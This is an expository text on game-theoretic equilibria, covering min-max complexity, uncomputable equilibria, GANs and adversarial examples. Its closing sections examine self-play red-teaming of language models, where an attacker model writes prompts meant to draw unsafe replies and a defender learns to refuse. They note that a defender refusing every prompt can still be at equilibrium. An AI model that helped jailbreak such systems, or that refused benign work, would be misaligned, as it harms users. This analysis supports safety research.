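Sampling partly avoids the difficulty. Lipton and co-authors showed that games that are not zero-sum also have approximate equilibria with small mixtures, so an algorithm can try all mixtures of that size. For a fixed error, this search takes more than polynomial time in the number of strategies, but much less than exponential time.

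### Nonconvex min-max problems

When strategies are continuous, researchers often look for a pair of pure strategies instead of mixtures, for example when they train one machine-learning model against another. Suppose the strategies x and y each consist of d numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is smooth. If the payoff is concave in x and convex in y, a pure equilibrium exists by Sion's theorem. Algorithms can approximate one with a number of evaluations polynomial in d and in the number of digits of accuracy.

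Without these conditions, there may be no pure equilibrium. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the payoff sin(x + y), where x and y can be any real numbers. This game has no pure equilibrium, even if players can deviate only slightly. When a pure equilibrium exists, finding it is NP-hard in general, because if the opponent's choice does not affect the payoff, the problem is to maximise an arbitrary nonconvex function. Allowing mixed strategies does not make this case easier, since an optimal mixture can use only points that maximise the function.

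A more modest aim is an ε-stationary point, where neither player can gain more than ε to first order by moving towards another permitted point:

∇ₓu(x, y)·(x′ − x) ≤ ε and −∇ᵧu(x, y)·(y′ − y) ≤ ε for all x′ and y′.

Stationary points always exist. Let each player take a step in the direction that improves their own payoff fastest, and if the step leaves the permitted set, move to the nearest point in the set. This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and every fixed point is stationary. But stationarity is a weak condition. For the payoff sin(x + y), any pair with x + y = π/2 is stationary, but the payoff there is at its maximum, so the minimiser would gain from any small move.

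A single player can find an ε-stationary point with at most about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, because each step improves the payoff and the payoff is bounded. With two opposed players, no such quantity keeps improving, and their steps can cycle. If the payoff is nonconcave in x but convex in y, algorithms still find a suitable point in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

For payoffs with neither property, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis showed in 2021 that finding stationary points is in PPAD. They also proved that it is PPAD-hard, but only for problems where one player's choice can restrict the other's. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) still described the general problem as wide open when the players choose independently.

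Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding a stationary point is also PPAD-hard when the players choose independently. Many hardness proofs for general games make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game the other player would want to avoid being imitated. The proof instead encodes a logical circuit in the payoff. A node has the value 1 if a block of the maximiser's numbers is far from the matching block of the minimiser's, and 0 if the blocks are close. Two blocks may end up close when they should be far apart, but then they give a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem, so every stationary point solves one of the two hard problems.

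Three further results followed within months. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns about the payoff only by evaluating it and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in d, even if 1/ε grows only polynomially with d. This bound does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

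In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026), Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic payoffs with no squared variables and with each variable in at most three terms. That paper and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) also proved that finding equilibria is PPAD-hard in zero-sum games between two teams of two, where teammates share a payoff but choose separately.

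Games can be hard to solve even in low dimension. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player chooses a single number. It proves that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, so two more digits of accuracy multiply this minimum by ten. It also shows that the problem is hard for CLS, a subclass of PPAD that includes finding stationary points for a single player. Whether the problem is also PPAD-hard remains open. A grid search still solves these games in time polynomial in 1/ε, so the results rule out only much faster methods.

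### Exact equilibria that no program can compute

All these algorithms look for approximate solutions. In some continuous games, no program can compute an exact equilibrium, however long it runs. This follows from work by Peng and Peng in reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs. They proved that the existence of mixed equilibria in continuous games is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA₀, a base theory whose axioms provide, roughly, only those infinite sets that a program can compute.

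A binary tree is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every initial part of each of its strings. By weak König's lemma, every infinite binary tree has an infinite path, meaning an endless sequence whose initial parts all belong to the tree. The proof builds the path from the empty string by repeatedly adding a digit that leaves infinitely many continuations in the tree. No program can always find such a digit, because a branch can be very long and still end.

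In some trees, a program can decide which strings belong but no program can compute a path. To construct one, we number all programs and the places in a string from 0. The tree contains a string of length n unless, for some i below n, program i stops within n steps on input i and outputs the digit at place i of the string. The tree is infinite, because for every n we can choose digits that avoid these outputs. If program e computed a path, then on input e it would stop and output the path's digit at place e. But every path differs from that output at place e, so no program can compute a path.

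We can turn any infinite binary tree into a game. The maximiser picks an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and loses 2⁻ᵐ for every m where the first m digits are not in the tree. The minimiser has only one strategy. The set of sequences is compact, and the payoff is continuous because later digits matter less. A path through the tree loses nothing, so an optimal mixed strategy also loses nothing on average and therefore produces a string outside the tree with probability zero.

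If a program could compute the probability of every string under an optimal strategy to any accuracy, another program could compute a path by starting with the empty string and repeatedly adding a digit that keeps the probability positive. Approximate probabilities are enough to find such a digit, because at least one of the two options has at least half of the current probability. The tree above has no computable path, so the game has no computable equilibrium.

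Peng and Peng proved that the same equivalence holds for very smooth payoffs. Their games are symmetric, zero-sum and played on the unit square, and the payoffs are power series with rational coefficients that converge everywhere. For each string s they construct a polynomial whose rescaled average aₛ under any equilibrium mixture must satisfy

a = 1 for the empty string, aₛ = aₛ₀ + aₛ₁, and aₛ = 0 if s is outside the tree.

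If a mixture violated one of these equations, playing some number would earn a positive payoff against it, which cannot happen in equilibrium because a symmetric zero-sum game has value 0. The numbers aₛ can be negative, so they are not probabilities, but a program given them could still find a path by following strings for which aₛ is not zero. Some of these smooth games therefore have no computable equilibrium either, although their value is 0.

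An earlier proof by Peng, Peng and Yamazaki selected a convergent subsequence from equilibria of finite games. In general, this step needs a stronger theory, ACA₀, which proves that the set of all programs that eventually stop exists. Peng and Peng showed that the existence of equilibria does not imply ACA₀. Every computable continuous game has an equilibrium that does not contain enough information to compute which programs stop, although the equilibrium itself may be uncomputable.

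Proving that approximate equilibria exist requires only RCA₀. For any positive ε, a program can replace the game with one on a fine grid with rational payoffs, then test mixtures with rational probabilities one by one. Each test takes finitely many steps, and Nash's theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. *Proof of Constructive Version of the Fan-Glicksberg Fixed Point Theorem* describes a similar divide in constructive mathematics, where an existence proof must provide a method for finding the object. The exact fixed-point theorem has no constructive proof, but Sperner's lemma yields approximate fixed points.

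In the tree game, for example, a program can find a string of length N in the tree and append zeros forever. The resulting sequence loses at most 2⁻ᴺ. But the tree may contain no much longer string that begins with the one the program found, and the program's answer for a larger N may then start with different digits. The program can therefore find an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε without its answers converging to an exact equilibrium.

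## What is a mixed strategy when the players are neural networks?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input through layers, and each layer computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as the rectifier (ReLU), max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights to improve a payoff. When two networks train against each other, we can define a player's strategy as a list of weights, the function the network computes with those weights, or a probability distribution from which the player draws a network, but only the third definition guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

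### Weights, functions and distributions

Suppose a network has p weights, each between −R and R. The permitted lists of weights form a compact, convex cube, and the payoff is usually continuous in them. But it is rarely concave in the maximiser's weights and convex in the minimiser's, so Sion's theorem doesn't give a pure equilibrium. One reason is that different weights can compute the same function. The network

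f(x) = max(0, ax) + max(0, bx)

computes |x| when (a, b) is (1, −1) and also when it is (−1, 1), but halfway between them, at (0, 0), it computes 0. If |x| is the only function that is a best response, the weights that are best responses do not form a convex set.

The functions do not form a convex set either. A network with a single ReLU can compute max(0, x) or max(0, x − 1) but not their average, because the average bends at two points and the network's function bends at only one. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that convexity fails for every nonlinear activation function in common use. Without a bound on the weights, the set is often not closed. For example, a network with two tanh units can compute (tanh(x + h) − tanh x)/h for every positive h. As h shrinks, this function converges to the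 derivative of tanh, which no such network computes, and the weights 1/h grow without limit. If the weights are bounded, the set of functions is compact, because the function changes continuously with the weights.

If the weights are bounded and the payoff is continuous, Glicksberg's theorem gives an equilibrium in which each player draws a network at random from a probability distribution over weights.

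| Strategies | Compact | Convex | Payoff | Guaranteed solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded weights | Yes | Yes | Continuous, rarely concave-convex | A stationary point, if the payoff is smooth |
| Functions computed with bounded weights | Yes | No | Continuous, often concave-convex | No pure equilibrium in general |
| Distributions over bounded weights | Yes | Yes | Continuous, linear in each distribution | A mixed equilibrium |

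Even stationary points, as Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved, are hard to find in general.

### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in 2014. A GAN learns to imitate a collection of real data, such as photographs. One network, the generator, turns random noise z into an artificial example G(z). The other, the discriminator, receives an example x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The discriminator maximises and the generator minimises

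V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x in the first term comes from the real data.

The original analysis allows the discriminator to be any function and the generator to produce any distribution. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, sets out the proof. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the real and the generated data. At each x, the discriminator wants to maximise p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)), which is largest at

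D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

With this choice the payoff becomes −log 4 + 2·JS(p, q), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The generator therefore does best by setting q = p, and the discriminator's best response is to output ½ everywhere. This pair is a pure equilibrium because every generator gets the same payoff against a constant ½, and no discriminator does better than the constant ½ when q = p.

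This argument constructs the equilibrium directly, so it requires no existence theorem. But it assumes that the generator can match the data exactly. In practice the data are a finite training set, so such a generator would only reproduce the training examples.

For networks with bounded weights, Barnett instead applies Glicksberg's theorem. The theorem requires a continuous payoff, but log D(x) tends to minus infinity as D(x) approaches zero. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, mention that a common remedy is to replace log D with log(δ + (1 − δ)D) for a small positive δ. They credit the existence of a mixed equilibrium to von Neumann, but a continuum of weights requires Ville's or Glicksberg's extension.

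Arora and colleagues also describe a toy GAN with no pure equilibrium. The real data are three equally likely points on a circle, 120 degrees apart. The generator can produce only one point θ. The discriminator picks a point φ and scores every point on the circle, with a score of 1 at φ and nearly 0 at 120 degrees away. The payoff is the average score of the real data minus the score of θ.

If the generator knows φ, it can choose θ = φ and hold the payoff to about −2/3 or less. If the discriminator knows θ, it can place φ on a real point at least 120 degrees away and raise the payoff to about 1/3. So no pair (θ, φ) is an equilibrium. But if the generator draws θ from the three real points with equal probability, its outputs have the same distribution as the data, and the payoff is 0 for every φ. If the discriminator draws φ the same way, no θ has a higher average score than the real points,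 so the payoff is at least 0. These two mixtures therefore form an equilibrium.

### Generators that cannot match the data

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that several standard kinds of GAN can lack a pure equilibrium. Their simplest example is a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator's output can be any real number but changes at most as fast as its input. The payoff is

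E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))].

The real data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal noise, w lies between −1 and 1, and u can be any number. The generated data are therefore always less spread out than the real data.

Against any such generator, the discriminator has a best response that is convex and not constant, and gives high scores to extreme values. The average score of the generated data is then a convex, nonconstant function of u, so it has no maximum. The generator can always gain by shifting its output, so this pair is not an equilibrium.

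The same game does have a mixed equilibrium. The generator sets w = 1 and draws u from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² − 1. The sum z + u then has variance σ², so the mixture reproduces the data exactly and no discriminator can get more than 0. A constant discriminator guarantees 0. Glicksberg's theorem does not apply here because u is unbounded.

A pure equilibrium can exist even when the generator cannot match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar show this for a case where σ is below 1 and w must be at least 1. The generated data are then always too widely spread, but w = 1 and u = 0 form an equilibrium with the discriminator D(x) = −|x|. Any shift or extra spread would move the outputs further from zero on average and lower their score.

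They also tested three standard GAN designs on images of handwritten digits and of faces. After 200,000 training steps for the generator, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases the generator's objective improved quickly while its images deteriorated badly. The trained pairs were therefore not equilibria, even locally, although the generators had produced good images before this extra training. The experiment does not show whether these games had pure equilibria that training missed.

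### One network in place of a mixture

A single generator that receives random noise can sometimes produce the same output distribution as a mixture of generators. In the circle game, one network could use its noise to choose among the three real points. The game has no pure equilibrium only because it excludes such networks.

This replacement requires the payoff to depend only on the distribution of single outputs. The GAN payoffs above meet this condition because they average over one generated example at a time, so it makes no difference whether the player draws one generator before play or a new one for each example. It would matter if the discriminator received two examples together. In the circle game, a player who kept one generator would always produce two identical points, while one who drew again would often produce different ones. To imitate the mixture, a single network would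 have to make one random choice and use it for both examples, like the player who shows a coin twice. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) describes an extra random input of this kind in AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II, where it selects a way to open the game.

The discriminator can average the outputs of different networks instead of randomizing between them. Because the logarithm is concave, a discriminator that outputs the average of D₁ and D₂ does at least as well against any generator, in expectation, as choosing between them with equal probability.

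The set of permitted networks must also include one large enough to imitate the mixture. Arora and colleagues calculated how large a generator must be to fool every discriminator with p weights. They assume that the payoff is bounded and changes at a limited rate, and that some generator can produce outputs arbitrarily close to any given point. Drawing a real example and using a generator that outputs almost exactly that example then gives a mixture that imitates the data. By the sampling argument for small mixtures, a number of generators proportional to p/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to come within ε of the value.

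They then combine these generators into one network with one more layer. The noise passes through all the generators, and an extra random input selects one of them. The network adds a large negative number to the final sums of the others, so their ReLUs output zero. Because the network is continuous, it cannot switch abruptly from one generator to the next, so a small fraction of its outputs are blends. If each generator also has p weights, the combined network has roughly p²/ε² weights. Together with a discriminator that always outputs ½, it forms an approximate pure equilibrium against discriminators with p weights.

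The generator can reach such an equilibrium without learning the distribution of the data. Arora and colleagues show that a distribution concentrated on roughly p/ε² real examples can also fool every discriminator with p weights, even if the real data are far more varied.

A mixture of five generators and five discriminators was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. It reached an Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, of 7.72. A single pair scored 7.16, a single pair with about five times as many weights scored 7.34, and real images scored 11.24. Mixing therefore helped more than size alone, but five networks per player are far fewer than the theorem requires.

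### Classifiers under attack

Small changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. In the resulting game, one player chooses a classifier and the other, the attacker, moves each input by at most a distance ε. The attacker's payoff is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small example why both players may need to randomise.

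Half the inputs are at 0 and have the label −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and these have the label +1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. The classifier can be f₁(x) = −x − ½ or f₂(x) = x − ½, and the sign of its output is the predicted label. The attacker moves the inputs at −1 and 1 to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong, and must decide where to move the inputs at 0. The error rates are:

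| | Move 0 to −1 | Move 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1/2 |
| f₂ | 1/2 | 1 |

This game has the structure of matching pennies, so both players mix evenly in equilibrium, and the error rate is 3/4. Here too the draw must stay secret, because an attacker who knew which classifier was drawn could raise the error rate to 1.

A mixture of classifiers differs from a classifier that averages their outputs. The average of f₁ and f₂ is −½ for every input, so it always predicts −1 and has an error rate of only ½. In other cases averaging is worse than mixing. If an input with the label +1 gets +1 from one classifier and −3 from another, an even mixture is right half the time, but their average is always wrong. A single network can replace the mixture if it selects a classifier using a random input that the attacker cannot observe.

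Meunier and colleagues assume that the loss is measurable, lies between 0 and some fixed number, and is upper semicontinuous in the input. The ordinary error rate meets these conditions if the networks are continuous and an output of exactly zero counts as an error. The attacker may move each input at random within its permitted distance, and the resulting distributions of altered data form a compact, convex set. The other player may choose any probability distribution over the classifiers.

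They prove that this game has a value, so approximate equilibria always exist, and that the attacker has an optimal strategy. An exact equilibrium exists if there are finitely many classifiers, or if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights. The error rate is generally not lower semicontinuous, because it can jump up at weights where an output is exactly zero, even if the output is positive for weights arbitrarily close to them. So for a continuum of networks and the ordinary error rate, the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria. A bounded, continuous loss avoids the problem. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) derives mixed equilibria from this theorem for a slightly different version of the game.

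Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10. The mixtures' accuracy on attacked images was more than one percentage point higher than that of a single network trained against attacks. Training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four. The comparison used the better of two runs for each setting, and the attacks were approximate, so the evidence for a practical benefit is limited.

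### The limited-capacity minimax theorem

Gidel and colleagues extended the idea of replacing mixtures with larger networks to both players and to games other than GANs. Their theorem requires the payoff to be bilinear, meaning linear in each player's model when the other's is fixed. A model here is either the function a network computes or the distribution of its outputs. The Wasserstein GAN payoff is bilinear in the discriminator's function and the generator's distribution, but the logarithm in the original GAN payoff prevents it from being bilinear.

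The proof has three steps.

1. Take all the models that networks with s bounded weights can produce, and add all their averages and mixtures. After adding limits, both players' sets are compact and convex, so Sion's theorem gives an equilibrium with some value v.
2. By the sampling argument, each player can come within ε of v with an equal-weight combination of K small networks, where K is roughly proportional to s/ε², up to a logarithmic factor.
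3. Combine the K networks into one. To average functions, place the networks side by side and divide their final weights by K. To mix distributions, divide the range of the random input into K equal parts and let each part drive one network.

The last construction requires ReLU networks with a single random input, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Steep but continuous transitions between the parts cause a small error, which shrinks as the bound R on the weights grows.

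A combined network has about Ks weights, or roughly s²/ε². If the large networks have p weights, s is therefore roughly ε√p. More precisely, Gidel and colleagues prove that there are large networks w\* and θ\* with

max u(w, θ\*) − min u(w\*, θ) ≤ ε + 2L/R,

where L limits how fast the payoff changes with the models. The maximum and minimum are over small networks with s weights, and s is at least

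Cε√(p / log(R√p/ε))

for a constant C that depends on the game.

The large networks thus form an approximate equilibrium only against much smaller opponents. If we ignore C and the logarithm, a network with 100 million weights and ε = 0.01 has this guarantee against opponents with about 100 weights. At the same ε, the guarantee for a network with fewer than 10,000 weights covers no opponents. An opponent as large as the network it faces might still exploit that network.

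Gidel and colleagues think the theorem explains why practitioners succeed with a single pair of networks. These numbers make the explanation incomplete, since the two networks are often of similar size in practice. In their experiment, two networks learned a version of the Colonel Blotto game, where each player divides an army among three battlefields. The amount a player could gain by switching to a best response fell during training. However, the theorem did not cover these networks because they had 16 random inputs.

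## What do the theorems show about self-play training of language models?

In self-play, an agent trains against itself, a past version of itself or a copy in another role. For example, a language model can write prompts meant to draw harmful replies from a copy of itself, while the copy learns to reply safely. Papers on self-play often cite the existence theorems. It is easy to show that an equilibrium exists for language models, because length limits leave only finitely many possible texts. But some of these papers claim more than an equilibrium guarantees.

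### Finitely many prompts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1's vocabulary, the number of prompts of up to 2,048 tokens is about

128,000²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰.

Prompts shorter than the limit add less than a thousandth of a percent to the total. If replies have the same limit, there are as many replies as prompts. A deterministic plan assigns one reply to each prompt, so with N prompts and N replies there are Nᴺ plans. This number is finite, so von Neumann's theorem for finite games gives an equilibrium, and we need neither Tychonoff's theorem nor Glicksberg's.

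If the second player sees everything that affects the payoff, a pure equilibrium exists, and proving this doesn't require even von Neumann's theorem. Let r(a, d) be the second player's reward for giving reply d to prompt a. The second player answers each prompt with a reply that earns the highest reward, and the first player sends a prompt for which this highest reward is as low as possible. Neither can gain by deviating, and the value of the game is minₐ max_d r(a, d).

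### A challenger and a solver

*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model that takes images and text, one as challenger and one as solver. For each image, the challenger writes a claim labelled true and a slightly altered claim labelled false. The solver judges each claim without seeing its label. The challenger earns the negative of the solver's reward, plus a bonus for making the claims similar. This bonus depends only on the challenger's text, so subtracting it from the solver's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the solver's best responses.

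The existence proof assumes that each player's weights come from a compact set and that the payoff V is continuous, and it cites Glicksberg. This part is sound. With a length limit, V is a finite sum over possible texts, and the probability of each text changes continuously with the weights. But Qiu and colleagues then conclude that

max_θ min_φ V(θ, φ) = min_φ max_θ V(θ, φ),

where θ and φ are the weights of the solver and the challenger. Glicksberg's theorem does not imply this. It gives the equality for probability distributions over weights, and for single choices the equality can fail, as in the game with payoff (x − y)².

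To justify compactness, they point to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, and gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient. Clipping alone doesn't bound the weights, because small steps can add up. The two together can. Suppose each step replaces the weights w with

w′ = (1 − ηk)w − ηg,

where η is the step size, k is the decay rate, ηk is at most 1 and the gradient g has length at most c. If w has length at most c/k, then w′ has length at most (1 − ηk)c/k + ηc = c/k, so the weights stay within that distance of zero.

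This bounds the weights that training reaches, but in an equilibrium no player can gain from any permitted deviation, including one to weights that training never reaches. We can account for those weights by treating weight decay as a penalty of k|w|²/2 on each player's own weights. If the payoff lies between −B and B, any weights with |w|² > 4B/k do worse than setting all weights to zero, whatever the opponent does. Excluding them leaves a compact set, and the penalised game has a mixed equilibrium. Alternatively, a computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many networks of a given size, and any finite set is compact.

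Even so, the equilibrium may be useless. By the paper's formula, the solver's reward for an output s of T tokens is

±(−log π(s))/T,

where π(s) is the probability that the solver gave to this output, and the sign is plus if the verdict matches the label and minus otherwise. A solver that produces one output with certainty therefore earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. Now let the challenger submit the same claim twice, once with each label. Whatever the solver does, its expected rewards for the two copies cancel, and the challenger collects the full similarity bonus of 0.2.

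Neither player can improve on this pair of strategies. The solver earns 0 whatever it does, and the challenger can neither lower the reward of a fully certain solver nor get a larger bonus. The pair is an equilibrium even if the solver rejects every claim. The maxmin and minmax over weights nearly coincide in this game because networks can come close to these strategies, not because of Glicksberg's theorem.

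The existence of an equilibrium doesn't imply that training will converge to it or be stable, as the cycle of Nash's map in matching pennies illustrates. Qiu and colleagues also infer from existence that their method is a "stable adversarial learning framework", but in their longer runs the solver's reward on true claims collapsed to zero after about 3,000 steps because the solver increasingly rejected everything. A minimum reward of 0.4 for correct verdicts prevented the collapse for the full 5,000 steps.

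The main results come from runs without this minimum. These runs raised the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks from 64.6 to 66.0 percent. The training was useful, but the gain is not evidence that the players were near an equilibrium.

### Is a defender at equilibrium safe?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, draw a stronger conclusion from equilibrium. In their method, Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025, an attacker A sends a prompt a and a defender D replies with d. A reward model sets r(a, d) to −1 if the reply is unsafe and to a number from 0 to 1 if it is safe. The defender maximises the expected reward V(A, D) and the attacker minimises it. Their theorem states that, at an equilibrium (A\*, D\*), the defender replies safely to every prompt.

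The proof compares two deviations. Let D⁰ be a defender that refuses every prompt. A refusal is safe, so its reward is at least 0. Since D\* is a best response to A\*,

V(A\*, D\*) ≥ V(A\*, D⁰) ≥ 0.

Now suppose that D\* replies unsafely to some prompt a. The attacker could send a every time. Since A\* is a best response to D\*,

V(A\*, D\*) ≤ V(a, D\*) = −1,

which is a contradiction.

The defender can always refuse, which guarantees it an equilibrium payoff of at least 0. Because the game is zero-sum, this bound holds for every prompt, since the attacker would gain by sending any prompt on which the defender scored below 0. An attacker with other aims might have no reason to send that prompt.

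The equation V(a, D\*) = −1 assumes that the defender gives a single reply to each prompt. Language models usually sample their replies, and V(a, D\*) is then an average. For such a defender the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If a reply is unsafe with probability p and safe replies earn at most 1, then

0 ≤ −p + (1 − p),

so p can be as high as ½.

Some equilibria reach this limit. Suppose there are two prompts. For the first, a refusal earns 0 and every other reply is unsafe. For the second, a helpful safe reply earns 1. The attacker always sends the first prompt and the defender refuses it. If the attacker sent the second prompt, the defender would give the helpful reply or an unsafe one with equal probability. The attacker gets 0 on average from either prompt and has no reason to switch, so this is an equilibrium. Refusing both prompts is also part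 of an equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee a helpful defender either.

If training reaches only an ε-equilibrium, each comparison loses up to ε:

V(a, D\*) ≥ V(A\*, D\*) − ε ≥ V(A\*, D⁰) − 2ε ≥ −2ε.

The probability of an unsafe reply can then be as high as ½ + ε. If the defender is deterministic, any ε below ½ still implies safety on every prompt, because no single reply has a reward strictly between −1 and 0. But ε must bound the attacker's best deviation among all 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ prompts, not just those a trained attacker finds. Also, "safe" means only that the reward model rates the reply as safe.

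### A ban on refusals and a shared model

A defender that refuses everything is useless, so the actual training also penalises refusals of benign prompts. It rewards the attacker for keeping harmful starting prompts harmful and benign ones benign, and it rewards both players for following a set format. Liu and colleagues interpret these extra goals as constraints: the defender must not refuse benign queries, and the attacker must remain able to write benign prompts. They state that the theorem "applies verbatim" to the constrained game.

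The theorem may still hold, but its proof needs changes because it uses a defender that always refuses, which is no longer allowed, and an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt, which may not be allowed either. Suppose half of the attacker's prompts must be harmful and half benign, and let b be the average reward on the benign half at equilibrium. If the defender refused every harmful prompt and changed nothing else, the overall reward would be at least b/2. If some harmful prompt got an unsafe reply, the attacker could use it for the whole harmful half, and the reward would be b/2 − ½. The equilibrium reward would then have to be at least b/2 and at most b/2 − ½, which is impossible, so no harmful prompt gets an unsafe reply. The same argument covers benign prompts if each has a safe reply that is not a refusal. With that assumption, the theorem holds for deterministic defenders.

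In practice, Liu and colleagues use penalties instead of strict constraints. If the penalty for a prompt that breaks a rule is larger than the attacker's gain from an unsafe reply, the attacker will not send that prompt. The defender's strategy can then be unsafe on that prompt and still be part of an equilibrium.

The same model also plays both roles, with different instructions for each. The proof changes one player's strategy while the other's stays fixed. If the model can play any attacker strategy together with any defender strategy, sharing weights doesn't affect the proof. Otherwise, a change that makes the model refuse more prompts may also change its attacks, so the one-sided changes used in the proof may not be possible.

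The proof would apply again if two copies of the model, with separately chosen weights, played both roles against each other. This game is symmetric and zero-sum, so it has a symmetric equilibrium if the weights are bounded and the payoff is continuous. But that equilibrium may require the players to draw their weights at random, so the theorems do not guarantee a single set of weights that is at equilibrium in both roles.

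### What the Self-RedTeam experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Four already had safety training, and the fifth was a version of Llama 3.1 without its safeguards. The training set had 26,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the defender received the rest unchanged. The classifier WildGuard judged the results. The main version also trained on examples of helpful replies to preserve the quality of ordinary answers.

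The table compares the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before training, after training on fixed prompts, and after self-play. Both trained versions used the helpful examples.

| | Original | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
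| Wins against GPT-4o on general instructions | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

All three rows about safety use prompts written to mislead the model. Self-play did better than fixed prompts on both harmful sets but slightly worse on benign prompts. The advantage was less consistent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell to 48.9 percent with self-play and 56.6 percent with fixed prompts, but the rates on HarmBench were almost equal (16.1 and 15.9 percent). Self-play also produced 50 percent more training samples, which may explain part of its advantage.

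An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3 percent of its attempts, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 percent. This fits the theory, since an attacker benefits from varying its tactics only if the defender adapts.

During training, the defenders became harmless in nearly 100 percent of exchanges with their own attacker. Other automated attackers still succeeded some of the time. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent for an attacker that sends single prompts, and from 76 to 66 percent for one that holds longer conversations. The theorem covers only exchanges of one prompt and one reply. Because single-prompt attacks of this kind still succeed, the trained defender lacks the safety that the theorem guarantees at equilibrium.

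### Optimal replies to every prompt

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and the defender as separate models because they expect opposing goals to pull shared weights in conflicting directions. They point out that Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only on average. Their own theorem uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's strategy to be optimal at every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

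The theorem assumes that a reply is safe exactly when its reward is at least 0, and that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal. It concludes that every reply the defender gives with positive probability is safe. An optimal defender is best-responding, so for each prompt it gives positive probability only to replies with the highest reward, which exists because there are finitely many replies. The fallback's reward is at least 0, so the highest reward is too.

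This excludes the defender that tosses a coin on the second prompt. But the proof uses neither the attacker nor the zero-sum payoffs. It relies on the assumption that the defender replies optimally everywhere, which is close to the conclusion.

A language model usually cannot meet this assumption exactly, because it computes the probability of each token with a function that never returns zero. Unless a cut-off is added, it gives every text some positive probability, including unsafe ones. An approximate version is more useful. If the defender's expected reward on each prompt is within ε of the best possible, and unsafe replies earn at least g less than the best reply, then the probability of an unsafe reply is at most ε/g.

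The rewards that Wen and colleagues use differ from those in their theorem. Part of the reward depends on whether the attacker started from a harmful or a benign prompt, which the defender does not see. The same final prompt could come from either, so it does not begin a subgame. The defender's rewards are:

| Starting prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
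| Benign | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The theorem's conclusion still holds. In both rows a safe answer earns 2 more than an unsafe one, so an unsafe answer is never optimal, whatever the defender believes about the starting prompt. With g = 2, a defender whose expected reward is within 0.1 of the best on every prompt answers unsafely at most 5 percent of the time.

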